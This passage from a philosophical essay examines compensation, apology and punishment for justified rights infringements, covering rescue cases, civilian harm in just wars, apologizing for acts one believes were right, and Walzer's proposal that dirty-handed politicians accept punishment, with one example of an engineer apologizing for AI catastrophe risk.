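The hiker both broke the window and gained from breaking it, so we cannot tell from his case which of these makes him liable. *Compensation & Proportionality in War* (Bazargan-Forward, 2017) separates the two with a case in which a trolley is about to kill twelve people. They can save themselves by throwing a rock at a switch, but this would send the trolley down another track, where it would cut off a woman's arm. If the twelve throw the rock, they owe her compensation. If a passer-by pulls the switch instead, it is harder to say whether he owes it, they do, or both. But if they had hired him as a bodyguard and authorized him to pull it, they would clearly owe her compensation along with him, even though he was the one who harmed her.

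The later paper goes a little further. Bazargan-Forward concludes that when a rescuer, with the consent of the person she saves, shifts harm from that person to a bystander, the person saved must compensate the bystander if the attacker who caused the emergency cannot. People who neither asked for the help nor wanted it are exempt. The cyclist the driver saved may have been in no condition to ask, but he presumably wanted to live, so on this reasoning he seems a better candidate than the driver to pay for the fence.

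Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, agrees that the duty to compensate need not fall on whoever did the harm. Her main example is a military operation that rescues people from atrocities but injures some of them. Suppose soldiers stop a massacre, and a villager who would otherwise have died loses a leg in the fighting. The usual test compares her condition with what it would have been without the soldiers, so it finds no loss to compensate. Eggert thinks we should sometimes compare it instead with what it would have been if people had acted as they ought to. The killers would then not have attacked the village and the villager would still have her leg, so by this comparison she has suffered a loss.

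This answer is attractive, and it seems to imply that the killers should pay compensation before the soldiers do. It gives less guidance about the driver, because the cyclist may have been injured without anyone doing wrong, for example by hitting a pothole.

Philosophers have given several reasons why people who gain from a justified harm should compensate the victim. Fornaroli, in *On corrective and distributive requirements*, discusses the Beneficiary Pays Principle, which says that people who benefit from an injustice may have to help its victims even if they were not at fault. He argues that the principle makes sense only as one about distributing benefits and burdens fairly, not about correcting what somebody did. A principle about injustice also does not obviously apply to a justified rescue. Hecht rejects this principle and another based on fairness in *Permissible Rights Infringements,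 Benefits, and Compensation* (2021). She instead proposes a Special Duty Principle, which says that beneficiaries have a special duty to alleviate the victim's harm. She argues that this duty is particularly stringent because the beneficiaries and the victim stand in a "morally tragic relationship". The twelve on the trolley track and the woman who lost her arm presumably stand in such a relationship, since saving them meant harming her.

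Slavny thinks fairness can require people to pay in proportion to how much they benefit from a risky activity, and can also require payment from whoever could have avoided the risk most easily. Fornaroli asks why, if fairness is the concern, only these people and the victim should be candidates to bear the loss, when a rich stranger could pay more easily than any of them. One answer is that a rich stranger has no more reason to help the farmer than to help someone whose fence blew down in a storm, while the cyclist is alive because of what happened to the farmer's fence.

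These arguments leave open how much the driver owes if the cyclist cannot pay. Under Slavny's idea of responsibility for outcomes, she would owe part of the compensation. He thinks people have reason to prevent themselves from causing harm, and can often do this afterwards by repairing it. Fornaroli objects that someone who causes harm innocently is just a bystander who is well placed to help, so another bystander who could do twice as much good for slightly more effort should step in first. That may be right about a person who falls on someone by accident, but the driver chose to go through the fence. Even if the cyclist should pay, it would be unreasonable to leave the farmer to find him.

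### Civilians harmed in just wars

A country that fights a just war of self-defence will almost certainly kill and injure civilians who have done nothing to forfeit their rights. In both of his papers, Bazargan-Forward argues that these civilians have a claim to compensation, and that the aggressor should pay first because its attack made the harm necessary. If the aggressor cannot pay, the duty passes to the defending state, which did the harm and gained from it. In the 2017 paper, he adds that the duty also passes if the aggressor can pay but refuses, because the aggressor's reason for not paying doesn't affect what the defender owes the victims. The defender can then demand repayment from the aggressor.

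Whether a state intends to compensate its victims also affects whether it may fight in the first place. Suppose that a trolley will cut off twelve people's arms unless a passer-by diverts it, in which case it will cut off one other person's arm. The victim will get no compensation if neither the passer-by nor the twelve will ever have any money, or if the twelve are rich but refuse to pay. Bazargan-Forward thinks diverting the trolley is harder to justify in the second case, because the refusal treats the victim as disposable and so makes the infringement worse. But the passer-by may still divert a trolley to save twelve lives if it will cut off only half of someone's little finger, even if bigotry would lead the twelve to refuse to pay.

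The 2026 paper reaches a stricter conclusion on different grounds, the constraint of necessity in the laws and ethics of war, which forbids soldiers to do more harm than they need to. A strike followed by compensation does less harm overall than the same strike without it. A state that could compensate its victims but does not has therefore chosen the more harmful option, and Bazargan-Forward concludes that its strikes were unjust no matter how much good they did.

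This implies that a strike that saved a city could turn out to be unjust because the state did not pay compensation years later. That sounds too strict, but the state could have both saved the city and acted justly by paying. The passer-by at the trolley switch has no such option, because she is penniless and cannot make the twelve pay. The argument's most doubtful implication concerns what others may do before the harm is done. Bazargan-Forward thinks that if a defender has made it clear that she will not pay, and nobody could force her to pay later, other people may sometimes stop her from defending herself in a way that would injure a bystander. They would be letting her attacker harm her in order to prevent a smaller harm to someone else, and it is not clear that her refusal to pay can justify that. The attacker himself may not stop her, since he could protect the bystander by ending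 his attack.

In practice, victims rarely receive the compensation that these arguments support. The United States made "condolence payments" to some of the civilians its forces harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq, but described the payments as expressions of sympathy that admitted no moral or legal responsibility. According to a Defense Department memorandum, the payments helped commanders keep up friendly relations with local people. As a result, Bazargan-Forward reports, most of the civilians whom American air strikes harmed in places with few ground troops, such as Mosul and Raqqa, got nothing.

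The government spent far more on general aid. In 2019 its development agency had $10 million for war-affected civilians in Afghanistan, about 65 times what the Defense Department paid out there, and $7.5 million for those in Iraq, about 30 times what the department paid out there. Bazargan-Forward considers this aid admirable but denies that it fulfills the duty to compensate victims, because a new hospital compensates a man for his house only to the extent that he personally benefits from it. This seems correct if the duty is owed to him because of what was done to him, but the point is weaker if all that matters is that his society recovers.

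Another worry is that regular payments would make armies more careless, because they could treat dead civilians as an expense. Bazargan-Forward suspects the payments would make armies more careful, since officials dislike expenses. This guess about bureaucracies is somewhat plausible, but less so for a very rich state paying very small sums.

### Land and speech

American law compensates landowners much more generously than other people whose rights it overrides. When the government takes someone's land to build a road or a hospital, the Constitution entitles her to "just compensation" even though the government was right to take it. Schauer contrasts her with a speaker who has done nothing wrong but whose audience becomes violent. The police must first try to control the crowd. If that fails and a clear and present danger of mass violence remains, they may stop the speech. The speaker receives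 no compensation, even though she, like the landowner, has lost the exercise of a constitutional right for the public good.

University admissions provide another example besides speech. Barbara Grutter sued the University of Michigan Law School after it rejected her under an affirmative action policy. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the policy because it served a compelling interest. On Schauer's reading, the Court implicitly accepted that the school had justifiably denied her right to equal protection, so she too received no compensation.

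Schauer suggests that this may be a real anomaly, in which case the law should take compensation more seriously for rights other than property. He also suggests that a different account of how rights work could justify the present practice. A more ordinary explanation is that land has a market price and a lost speech does not, although courts often put a figure on pain and other things that nobody sells. Another is that paying silenced speakers might encourage people to provoke crowds for money. Neither is a reason to think that the speaker lost less than the landowner.

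Fairness does not explain the difference either. The public gets the road and pays for the land through taxes, much as the cyclist might pay for the fence. But the public also benefits when the police prevent a riot. If beneficiaries should pay for what they gain at another person's expense, the speaker seems to have a claim too, even if a small one.

The speaker has no repair costs to claim, and neither do people whom a risky project endangers but never injures. But Schauer notes that redress need not be money, and an apology or a sincere expression of regret might sometimes count. The police could at least tell the speaker that she had done nothing wrong and explain why they stopped her.

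## Apologizing for an act one believes was right

Apology is harder to make sense of than compensation, though it might seem the easiest of these duties to accept because it requires no money. The driver can pay the farmer for his fence without believing that she did anything wrong, but it is not clear that she can apologize to him without believing that she did.

1. A person who sincerely apologizes for an act believes that it was wrong.
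2. She also commits herself not to do it again.
3. Someone who thinks her act was justified does not believe it was wrong, and in the same situation she would do it again.

It follows that nobody can sincerely apologize for an act she thinks was justified. If so, the driver can hardly have a duty to apologize, unless she has a duty to do so insincerely.

### What an apology adds

The driver could do several things at the farmer's door that people loosely call saying sorry. She could confess that she broke his fence. If she had skidded on ice, she could offer an excuse, but she was saving the cyclist's life, so she has a justification instead. She could also express regret about the fence, as could a neighbour who had nothing to do with it.

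The driver could instead acknowledge what she did by telling the farmer that she broke his fence without asking, and that he now has work and expense because of her. People sometimes do this officially, for instance before a truth commission. An acknowledgment goes further than a bare confession because it explains why the act matters to the other person, but she can give one without saying that she should have acted differently.

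An apology seems to be more than admitting a wrong, regretting it and promising not to repeat it. In *The Apologetic Stance*, Helmreich (2015) imagines that Jack has revealed a scandalous secret of Jill's. When she questions him, he admits that he told and that it was wrong, and says that he regrets it because it was wrong and won't do it again, but he still hasn't apologized. Helmreich thinks that someone who apologizes also offers whatever he is doing to make up for the wrong as less than he owes, and asks the victim to accept it anyway. Without such an offer, even full compensation could suggest that he is entitled to wrong her whenever he is willing to pay.

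*What Goes On When We Apologize?* (Bennett 2022) lists what philosophers usually expect of an unreserved apology. The speaker says sorry to the person she wronged, admits fault, and credibly commits not to repeat the act. She also shows remorse, offers to make amends, and behaves humbly, all in proportion to the wrong. The driver could do much of this, but she cannot admit a fault she doesn't think she has, or promise to leave the next cyclist by the roadside.

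### The case for regret alone

On the standard view, someone who believes her act was right should not apologize for it. Bovens (2021), in *Reconciliation*, gives the example of a doctor who chooses a treatment because all the medical evidence favours it. The patient dies from an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen. The doctor may say she is sorry that the patient died, but she need not apologize for choosing the treatment.

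This seems right about the doctor, but the driver knew that she would break the fence, and the farmer had not agreed to it. The doctor did not know that the treatment would do any harm, and her patient presumably agreed to it. Bovens comes closer to the driver's situation with a parent who misses an appointment because his child has suddenly fallen ill. Bovens first suggests that the parent should apologize and make up for any loss to the other person, then wonders whether an expression of regret would be enough, but doesn't decide.

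Bennett (2026), in *The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice*, takes a firmer view. He treats apology as a way of acknowledging responsibility for wrongdoing and marking how serious it was. In his example, Bryson and his friends spend a night drinking behind a row of houses, where they keep the residents awake and damage their fences and gardens. A few days later Bryson climbs onto a table in the pub and apologizes. He has no money, and the residents have probably done the repairs already, so he offers to work in their gardens. Bennett thinks Bryson's obligations come from the wrong itself and don't depend on any remaining damage. But he also thinks only someone at fault has obligations of this kind, so on his view the driver has nothing to apologize for, even if she did more damage than Bryson.

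Many victims would find that hard to accept. Bennett reports that the reparations commission of the Caribbean Community, an association of Caribbean states, criticizes European governments for offering only "statements of regret" about slavery. The commission wants them to accept responsibility, commit to not repeating the wrong and promise repair. The farmer might say that he too has received only a statement of regret. But slavery had no justification, so those governments are withholding a true admission of wrongdoing, whereas the driver, if she was right, has no wrongdoing to admit.

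Even on the standard view, the driver should go to the farmer and explain herself, whether or not she can apologize to him. Dishaw (2024), in *Moral Understanding Between You and Me*, distinguishes owing someone an apology from owing him a justification, and he thinks that permissibly infringing a person's right can be enough to make you owe him a justification. The person who infringed the right has to give the justification herself. If someone pulls out of a camping trip for good reasons, her friend can reasonably expect to hear the reasons from her, even if a third person has already passed them on.

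### Wronging someone without acting wrongly

One possible solution to the puzzle is to weaken the first premise. Perhaps a person who apologizes must believe only that she wronged the person she is speaking to, not that her act was wrong overall. If the farmer kept his right during the emergency, as Eggert would say, the driver can acknowledge his right to an unbroken fence and apologize for acting against it, while still thinking she was right to save the cyclist.

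This gives the farmer something he could reasonably want. Dishaw argues that a good apology takes up the victim's own reasons for objecting. In 2020 the American football player Drew Brees criticized people who knelt during the national anthem to protest against racial injustice, and he apologized within a day. The commentator Michael Wilbon believed that the apology was heartfelt, but complained that Brees still did not see that he had angered people by questioning the patriotism of black Americans. Similarly, the farmer may care less about the wheat than about someone treating his land as a road. The driver shows that she understands this complaint if she admits that she acted against his right, rather than apologizing only for the expense.

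The bystander could not agree with every complaint about what she did. Suppose the man on the side track has a mother who thinks that nobody should have turned the trolley. The bystander can agree that the man had a right not to be killed, but not that she should have let the five die. Dishaw thinks that unreasonable people forfeit part of their claim to a shared understanding, and his example is someone who treats a five-minute delay as an affront to his honour. The mother is not unreasonable, since many thoughtful people believe that it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save others. By Dishaw's standard, the bystander's apology would remain incomplete, though the mother might still prefer it to an explanation alone.

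A specificationist cannot use this solution either, because she would have to tell the farmer that she had wronged him, which she believes is false.

### A different promise

The second premise is also open to doubt. Helmreich points out that people apologize on their deathbeds, when they have no future conduct to promise, and to strangers they will never meet again. Bovens adds that weak-willed people's apologies can seem genuine even when they know they will offend again. In support of the premise, Philosophy Now's *Apt Apologies* suggests that English may lack a stock reply to "I'm sorry" because the speaker is committing herself not to repeat the offence, so an automatic pardon would come too soon.

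The dying man and the weak-willed man both wish they had acted differently, but the driver doesn't. Their examples show that someone can apologize without expecting to behave better, but not that the driver can apologize while standing by what she did.

She could instead promise to try to prevent the same situation from arising. The parent who missed the appointment can find someone who can sit with a sick child at short notice. The driver can ask the farmer for a key to his gate. Neither has to disown the original choice, and the farmer gets what he probably wants most, which is that nobody drives through his fence again.

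A promise of this kind partly answers a complaint in Davis's *Contra Pace on When to Apologize*, a reply to Ben Pace on the internet forum LessWrong. Pace thinks that people can apologize for a harm they have caused, and treat it as a debt, without intending to change their behaviour. He will keep making risky jokes, for example, but if one upsets someone, he will feel that he owes that person a small favour. Davis answers that the least a victim can ask is that the offender become less likely to do it again. If he refuses even that, she has reason to doubt that he would make any larger amends. A conference organizer who stands by his decision not to serve kosher food may politely say that he is sorry, but in Davis's view he is only expressing sympathy.

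One commenter disagreed, and described offering $200 for the inconvenience of an unusually loud event to a neighbour, who seemed to think the money would make up for it. Although the money did not reduce the noise, the offer was specific and the neighbour could have refused it or asked for more, so it avoids much of what is suspicious about Pace's unspecified favours.

The promise to change the circumstances means little if the speaker has little power to change them. The driver can get a key, but the engineer stays because her company would go ahead without her, and she may be able to do very little about that. She also goes back to work the next morning, so when she says "I would do it again," she is describing what she is already doing. The first premise still stands, because someone can promise to prevent a situation from recurring without having anything to apologize for.

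### Apology as relief

In *Sorry for Being Right*, Saracino (2024) gives up both premises. He argues that a person who harms blameless people has a duty to relieve their suffering if she can do so without unreasonable burden, even when she was right to harm them. An apology is a suitable way to relieve it, so she ought to apologize.

Saracino asks us to imagine that the mother of the man on the side track knocks at the bystander's door in tears and asks why she killed him. Few people could tell her that they had nothing to apologize for. Saracino argues that if the bystander expressed sorrow and explained that she did the right thing, she would only be insisting again that her decision was correct, when the mother needs someone to recognize the value of her son's life. The bystander should say exactly what she did and address the mother directly. She need not accept blame, promise to reform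 or wish that she had chosen differently, because she regrets the situation that forced the choice on her, not the choice itself. Saracino thinks that refusing blame makes her more credible, since it would be hypocritical to claim that she would now let the five die.

Saracino's main historical example is Winston Churchill's decision in late 1940 to bomb German cities. He assumes for the sake of argument that the decision was right, and sets aside later raids such as the one on Dresden. He thinks Churchill or one of his successors should still have apologized to Germans whose blameless relatives the bombing killed, above all to the families of infants. No British government did so. Post-war governments instead denied the bomber crews a campaign medal of their own, which Saracino finds inconsistent if the crews had carried out a justified decision.

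One objection is that this would make people apologize far too often. A woman who gets a job harms the other applicants, but she surely owes them no apology. Saracino answers that people who enter a competition accept the risk of losing, while a railway worker does not accept the risk that someone will send a trolley at him. That seems right, and the people the engineer's project endangers are more like the railway worker.

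A harder objection comes from Bennett's earlier paper. He imagines a man whose friend once wronged him. The man knows that his friend is sorry, trusts him again, and gets on well with him, but the friend has never apologized and the matter still feels unfinished. Since the friend has already repaired the harm, Bennett concludes that an apology must do something other than repair harm. Saracino could reply that this case involves actual wrongdoing, and that his account describes a different kind of apology for people who did nothing wrong. But then it is doubtful that this second kind is more than a sympathetic acknowledgment.

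The mother might also dislike the reason she is given this apology. If its purpose is to relieve her grief, the bystander should choose her words for their effect, and Saracino says in a footnote that appearing honest might be enough. The bystander would also owe the mother nothing further if a counsellor had already consoled her. That seems wrong, since the mother could still expect to hear from the person who turned the trolley. An anonymous reviewer suggested to Saracino that the point of apologizing may be to answer to the victim as an equal, not to make her feel better. Saracino treats this as compatible with his view, but it looks like a better foundation for that view than relieving grief.

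His account also gives the engineer little to apologize for as long as her project has hurt nobody. He counts any setback to people's interests that they experience as harm, so frightening them may be enough. But then she would be apologizing for a harm she caused mainly by telling them about the danger.

### Asking for forgiveness

Victims often complain that people who apologize without admitting fault are asking for forgiveness while conceding nothing. *The Philosophy of Saying Sorry* (The Philosopher, 2010) describes the heads of several collapsed British banks, who began their evidence to a parliamentary committee by apologizing profoundly for the crisis. It soon became clear that they regretted only how badly things had turned out. One of them, Andy Hornby of HBOS, said he did not think he was personally culpable.

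The complaint is fair if the speaker wants something in return. According to Bovens, accepting an apology restores the offender's standing as a moral equal. If the driver thinks she never lost that standing, the farmer has nothing to restore, and asking for his forgiveness would only be asking for reassurance.

But she doesn't have to ask. She can acknowledge what she did and let him respond as he likes. She can also concede points to her disadvantage, such as that she owes him for the fence and that he has good reason to be annoyed. Bennett would not call this an apology, and Saracino probably would. The farmer hears the same words either way, so it doesn't matter much what we call them. The one danger is that he may take "apologize" to mean that she would act differently next time, which she can prevent by telling him that she wouldn't.

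### Two statements by the engineer

The engineer cannot visit everyone her project endangers, but she can still apologize. Bennett thinks Bryson's apology in the pub was perfectly adequate, even though Bryson did not know exactly whom he had kept awake. The engineer might apologize at a public meeting in her town.

> I help train an AI model, and I think there is about a 2 in 100 chance that the project will end in a catastrophe. It could hurt you. None of you agreed to that risk, and you had a right not to have it forced on you. I'm sorry for my part in it. I'm going back to work tomorrow because I believe the danger would be slightly greater if I left. You may think I'm wrong, and you're entitled to be angry. I want rules that bind every company, so that nobody has to make this choice again. Next month I'll come back and tell you what I've done to get them.

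She could also have said this:

> I'm deeply sorry to anyone who feels anxious about AI. Those of us who build it lose sleep over it too. We face very hard choices and haven't always got everything right, but we take full responsibility and are committed to doing better. I hope you can forgive us.

The second statement sounds more like an apology because she takes responsibility, promises to improve and asks for forgiveness. But she is sorry only that her listeners are anxious, and never mentions that she is helping to put them in danger. She takes "full responsibility" without naming anything she did. Her promise to do better is insincere because she thinks she is already doing the right thing and has no particular change in mind.

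In the first statement she gives her listeners a number that they can hold against her, and admits that she is acting against a claim they have. A specificationist would have to leave out the sentence about their right and say only that they had not agreed. She doesn't pretend that she will stop, she promises something they can check in a month, and she lets them decide whether to forgive her.

Someone in the audience could still object, as Davis might, that the least she can do is stop. She can answer only with her reason for staying, so she has to let them question it. If they convince her that the project would be no more dangerous without her, she can't honestly repeat the statement next month, and she should leave the job.

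## Walzer's proposal that dirty-handed agents accept punishment

Whichever statement the engineer makes, she decides for herself what she owes for her part in the project. She picks the words and the promise, and nobody else judges whether she feels bad enough about the danger. Walzer thought that a person who does a serious wrong for good reasons should not have so much control over what they owe. In his 1973 essay on dirty hands, he tentatively suggested that such a person should accept punishment.

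### A corrupt deal and an order to torture

Walzer's milder example is a candidate who can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss over contracts for building schools. The candidate doesn't even want to consider it. Walzer finds this reluctance uninteresting if the idea merely makes him feel unclean. But the candidate may know that some people support him because they believe he doesn't make such deals, or he may suspect that he is tempted more by winning than by the good he could do. Walzer thinks that if enough depends on the election, we should hope he makes the deal, and that we want him to make it, rather than just anyone, because he has these scruples. Afterwards, if he is as good as we think, he will believe that he is guilty and not just feel bad.

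In Walzer's graver example, a politician has won office by promising to end a colonial war. He goes to the colony's capital to negotiate with the rebels and learns that bombs hidden in apartment buildings around the city will go off within twenty-four hours. He must first decide whether to authorize the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the bombs are. He denounced torture throughout his campaign and still believes it is always wrong, but he gives the order. Walzer holds that he did the right thing and also committed a moral crime, and that the only evidence he can now offer of his goodness is his willingness to acknowledge his guilt and bear it.

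Walzer uses a firing squad to separate guilt from guilty feelings. Some squads load a few of the rifles with blanks without telling the men which ones, so each man can hope that he killed nobody. If the execution is right, this spares innocent men pointless distress. But a man might believe that the prisoner is innocent and still take part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, he can't have taken that belief very seriously.

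All this assumes that a justified act can leave someone guilty, which consequentialists and specificationists deny. Those who accept the assumption still have to decide what should happen to the guilty person.

### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

Walzer compares three answers, starting with Machiavelli's. Machiavelli wrote that the founder of a republic may have to murder his brother, as Romulus did, and that "when the act accuses, the result excuses". On Walzer's reading, the murder remains bad even if the republic flourishes, and people overlook it because they are pleased with the republic. If success made the murder right, politicians would not need to learn how not to be good, which is what Machiavelli claimed to teach. A founder who succeeds receives power and glory. Machiavelli names no penalty for him and doesn't tell us what he thinks of himself.

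The German sociologist Max Weber describes a political hero who uses violence knowing that he will lose his soul, and who suffers for it ever after. Walzer values this self-awareness but complains that the sufferer "himself fixes the price he pays". If two ministers each order a prisoner's torture, one might sleep badly for a week while the other is miserable until he dies. Each man's suffering depends on his own conscience, and neither the prisoner nor the public has any say in it. We can't even check that the first minister slept badly. Walzer says that we suspect such people of masochism or hypocrisy, and that we are often wrong but not always.

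Walzer therefore wants other people to have a part in the politician's suffering. Public suffering confirms that the act was wrong, and this may require more suffering than the politician would choose. But Walzer also wants the suffering to end, because he doesn't want people who think their souls are lost to govern. A politician with dirty hands has committed a "determinate crime" and must undergo a "determinate penalty", after which his hands are as clean as human hands can be. Walzer mentions in a footnote that Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, thought soldiers who had killed in war should perhaps abstain from communion for three years. Basil was more concerned with impurity than with guilt, but his proposal has three features that Weber's account lacks: the soldier doesn't choose the length of his penance, everyone can see whether he takes communion, and the penance ends after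 three years.

Walzer finds a similar idea in *The Just Assassins*, a play by Albert Camus about Russian terrorists who kill and are prepared to hang for it. Their execution completes what they set out to do, and they die happy. Walzer thinks the play exaggerates a sensible doctrine, which he explains by comparing it to civil disobedience. Someone who breaks a law for moral reasons and then goes quietly to jail acknowledges responsibility for breaking it. A politician who orders torture could acknowledge responsibility in the same way, but he has broken a moral rule for reasons of state, and the state is unlikely to jail him. Walzer admits that, apart from the priest in the confessional, there is no authority to whom we could give the job of punishing him.

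This is why Walzer says only that he is "inclined" to find Camus's view the most attractive of the three. His reason is that it makes us at least imagine a punishment that fits the crime, and so look closely at what the crime was. He does conclude that we must make sure the politician is punished, but adds that we can't do this without dirtying our own hands.

The comparison with civil disobedience also supports less than Walzer wanted. A protester who sits at a segregated lunch counter may accept jail to show that she is sincere, or that she respects the law in general, without conceding that she did wrong. If the politician resembles her, he can accept a penalty without being guilty of anything.

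### What Levy and Meisels object to

Walzer said that he was not defending any theory of punishment. Stephen de Wijze (2012), in *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'*, finds traces of three theories in Walzer's essay and argues that none fits the politician's case. Retributivists justify punishment on the grounds that the offender deserves it, but the politician did what he ought to have done. Consequentialists justify it as a way to prevent harm, but we would want the next politician to give the same order. On communicative theories, punishment conveys disapproval and invites the offender to repent, but the politician also deserves our thanks.

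Neil Levy (2006), in *Punishing the dirty*, accepts that such people have dirty hands but concludes that we should not punish them. As de Wijze reports the argument, Levy thinks that people deserve punishment only if they are to blame, and that they are to blame only if they could have avoided doing wrong. The politician who ordered the torture could not, since letting the bombs go off would also have been wrong. In a democracy, any responsibility for the torture is shared by everyone for whose benefit he ordered it. Levy would have society confront what happened and compensate the victim in everyone's name.

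Levy also argues that anyone who punishes the politician for the sake of good effects is committed to judging acts in general by their effects, in which case the politician did nothing wrong. That doesn't follow, because a person can think that a prison sentence needs good effects to justify it without thinking that good effects are enough to justify torture.

The argument about blame is stronger. Walzer could reply that the politician might have avoided the situation by not choosing a career in which such choices are likely. But if he had good reasons to enter politics, that choice was not a fault either. And some people never chose their position. *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands* (Leo Zaibert, 2023) describes Chaim Rumkowski, whom the Nazis put in charge of the Jews imprisoned in the Łódź ghetto. Rumkowski helped deport people to places he had reason to think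 were even worse, because he believed he was preventing greater evils. His counterpart in Warsaw killed himself when the Nazis ordered him to help deport children. Zaibert declines to judge between them. If Rumkowski's belief was correct, it is hard to see how he could have deserved punishment.

Tamar Meisels (2007), in *Torture and the Problem of Dirty Hands*, focuses on those who punish. According to de Wijze, she has in mind an official who acted in good faith and with proper caution, at some risk to career and reputation. Meisels holds that punishing such an official would be like punishing the innocent, which she considers not ironic or paradoxical but "simply wrong". Suppose the residents of the apartment buildings would have begged the politician to give his order. If they later vote to imprison him for it, they condemn him for doing what they wanted.

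One could answer that wanting something done doesn't settle who should bear the burden. That works for compensation, since the residents could pay the prisoner through their taxes. It works less well for punishment, because if they also pay the politician's fine, they have hardly punished him. A better answer is that they could have agreed on the terms beforehand. If every minister takes office knowing that anyone who orders torture, for whatever reason, must stand trial and resign, then punishing a minister who later orders it doesn't betray him. This makes the penalty fairer, but it doesn't show that he deserves condemnation, which is what Meisels finds most objectionable.

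### How a penalty changes the decision

Walzer also wanted the politician to accept punishment because politicians act under uncertainty, and so commit crimes that they only think they ought to commit. He did not want them to do this too quickly or too often. A penalty might make them hesitate, but it could also keep them from acting when they should.

Suppose an official gives a weight of 10 to each life she expects to save, and a weight of 20 to the penalty she would suffer. If *n* is the number of lives she expects to save, she breaks the rule only when

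10*n* > 20, or *n* > 2.

Suppose also that breaking the rule is justified whenever an official can expect to save more than one life. An official acting on a hunch that has a 1 in 10 chance of saving three people expects to save 0.3 lives. That has a weight of 3, so the penalty rightly deters her. An official with a 90 per cent chance of saving two people expects to save 1.8 lives, so she ought to act. But the penalty deters her too, because its weight of 20 is greater than the 18 for the lives she expects to save.

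Halving the penalty to 10 would correct callous officials but still make scrupulous ones too timid. An official who cares nothing about the wrong she does to the prisoner will act when 10*n* > 10, which is exactly when she should. But a scrupulous official already gives that wrong a weight of 10, so with the penalty added, she acts only when 10*n* > 20. This is awkward for Walzer, who wanted such officials in office because of their scruples.

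A penalty also does little about overconfidence. If the official with the hunch is sure that it will save thirty people, she weighs 300 against 20 and goes ahead. Even the death penalty would not have deterred Camus's assassins, who regarded dying as part of the job. Deterrence is therefore a reason for some penalty, probably a small one, and a better reason for making officials show their evidence to someone else before they act.

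### De Wijze's three justifications

De Wijze agrees with Levy that the usual theories of punishment fail here, but thinks three other justifications succeed. He calls them catharsis, recognition of evil suffered, and causal responsibility.

Catharsis allows a person with dirty hands to atone through public penance for something terrible she has done, and to return to her community in good standing. De Wijze adapts this from Stephen Garvey's account of how ordinary wrongdoers atone, through repentance, apology, reparation and penance. He concedes that only penance carries over without complications, because a politician with dirty hands would rightly do the same again and so cannot repent in the ordinary way.

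This explains why a decent person might want to be punished, and why a private penance might not satisfy her. It is less clear how her need for cleansing could entitle others to punish her if she doesn't feel that need. De Wijze describes the punishment as a form of therapy, and people may usually refuse therapy. He also cites Walzer for the remark that a man does not lose his soul one day and find it the next, but Walzer is summarizing Weber there and goes on to disagree. If the remark were true, no penance could bring about catharsis.

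Recognition of evil suffered concerns the victim. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, de Wijze says that the evil of an act extends beyond the person who did it to those who suffered it. By accepting punishment, a dirty-handed agent shows that she understands this, even if her victim helped to create the emergency. He thinks politicians and revolutionaries especially need the reminder, since people who are sure they are relieving suffering can easily stop noticing the suffering they cause.

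This is the most persuasive of the three, because it gives the tortured man something he could reasonably want. But de Wijze himself asks why, on communicative theories, anyone has to send the message by punishing, and the same question applies here. A court could declare that the politician wronged the prisoner, or the state could apologize and pay him. One could answer that declarations are easy to make, so the prisoner may not believe them unless the politician also suffers some hardship. That seems right, but the hardship then needs to be only great enough for him to believe her, and it need not match the crime.

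The argument from causal responsibility relies on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who does terrible harm without meaning to, and on Oedipus, who blinded himself and went into exile for acts he had not understood when he committed them. De Wijze infers that we can justifiably punish people for some harms they caused but did not intend. This proves far too much, since it would be cruel to fine or imprison Bill, the careful driver who hit the boy on the sled. The argument also does not seem to apply to the politician, who intended the torture. And Oedipus chose his own penalty, which is what Walzer disliked about Weber's hero.

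De Wijze says that the three justifications together make the case for punishment irresistible to anyone who believes in dirty hands. The justifications make a fair case that a good politician has reasons to accept some burden in public, but they give much weaker support to forcing that burden on a politician who refuses it.

### Zaibert on the punisher's hands

Walzer worried that we cannot punish the politician without dirtying our own hands. Zaibert thinks this is true of all punishment. To punish someone is to try to make her suffer, which is a bad thing to do to anyone. The suffering is still bad when the punishment is justified. A judge who rightly sends a burglar to prison has therefore done something much like what the politician did, though usually on a smaller scale.

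In *Punishing "Dirty Hands"* (2018), a discussion of Zaibert's book *Rethinking Punishment*, de Wijze points out that punishing dirty-handed politicians could lead to an endless regress. If punishing the politician dirties our own hands, someone must punish us, and then someone must punish them. In a democracy everybody would always have dirty hands, and the phrase would lose its force. De Wijze suggests a threshold, so that trivial punishments don't dirty the punisher's hands. This would exempt a parent who sends a child to bed early, but not a judge who sentences the politician to five years.

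The regress starts only if everyone with dirty hands must be punished. The judge might instead owe the politician only an explanation of the sentence and decent conditions in prison. This is a sensible view of judges, but it raises a problem for Walzer. If these are enough from a judge who justifiably makes someone suffer in prison, we need a reason why they would not be enough from the politician. The gravity of torture may be such a reason, but then the argument for punishing him depends on what he did and does not extend to everyone with a moral remainder.

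Zaibert also doubts that the crime and the penalty can be as determinate as Walzer hoped. It is hard to say how many years a minister should serve for an order that saved two hundred people. But courts have a similar difficulty with ordinary crimes and still pass sentences, and even a rough public penalty would mean that the minister does not decide the punishment. Zaibert disagrees with Walzer's rejection of Weber's view but does not give his reasons in the article.

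He is more helpful on the problem that no authority exists to punish the politician. Most philosophers who write about punishment discuss only punishment by the state, but people also punish their friends. Someone who reads a friend's diary and learns that she did something horrible may wonder whether to punish her, for much the same reasons as a court would. So even if no prosecutor will charge the politician, his party can expel him and his old friends can stop inviting him to dinner. These are real penalties, but they are hard to limit, and Walzer wanted a penalty that ends.

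### Blame, liability and loss of office

"Paying the price" could mean several things, and the objections to punishment do not apply to all of them. De Wijze adopts the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of punishment as a burden that someone with supposed authority imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed offence, typically to express censure. Blame requires neither authority nor a burden. For example, the tortured man's sister can blame the politician even if she has no authority over him and he never hears of it.

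A person can be legally liable to pay compensation without being censured, as the shipowner was in *Vincent*. Even if Levy is correct that the politician is blameless, the prisoner may still have a claim to compensation from the politician or the state.

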